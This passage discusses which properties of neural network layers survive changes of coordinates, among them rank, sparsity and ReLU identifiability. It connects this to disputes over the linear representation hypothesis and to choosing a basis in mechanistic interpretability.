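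Few properties survive such changes of coordinates. Near any one input, suitable coordinates can turn the matrix of a layer's derivatives into any other matrix of the same size and rank. The rank survives, so one can still claim that a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs passes on only 22 independent quantities. So does the shape of the set of inputs that share an output, such as whether it is one piece or two. Sparsity does not survive, because one can always choose coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. Since sparsity probably matters for understanding networks, advocates of the proposal look for reasons to allow fewer changes, for instance in the structure of the data or in how training starts.

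One reply is that identifiability already provides such a reason. If the layers on both sides must remain ordinary ReLU layers, we can't use lengths and angles as coordinates, because a weighted sum followed by ReLU can't in general convert them back. For identifiable weights, only the order and positive scaling of the units remain free. This reply is strong for networks covered by the uniqueness theorems. It is weaker for trained networks, which may be exceptions, and it doesn't cover changes that preserve the function only approximately.

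The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as the same network. Cain treats every hidden layer as having the full freedom of GL(d), because the next weight matrix can undo any invertible map. In an experiment with handwritten digits, such a map changed the cosine between two hidden vectors by 0.13 on average and replaced one or two of each vector's ten nearest neighbors, without changing any prediction. But applying such a map to a ReLU layer means inserting an extra linear map after the ReLU, which changes the architecture. Someone who cares only about what information a layer contains may accept that change, but someone who wants to know which operations the network performs has reason not to.

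The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, involves the same choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

People who agree on the symmetry group can still disagree about which basis best explains a network. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats the choice of basis as an experimental hypothesis that a model's responses can't settle, since a mechanism that looks sparse in one basis can look distributed in another. Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the basis is right either, because the direction may change the output without representing the concept. The paper therefore proposes tests on transformers compiled from known programs, where researchers can change the basis while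 keeping the algorithm the same. Researchers have no known program to compare against for a model trained on ordinary text.
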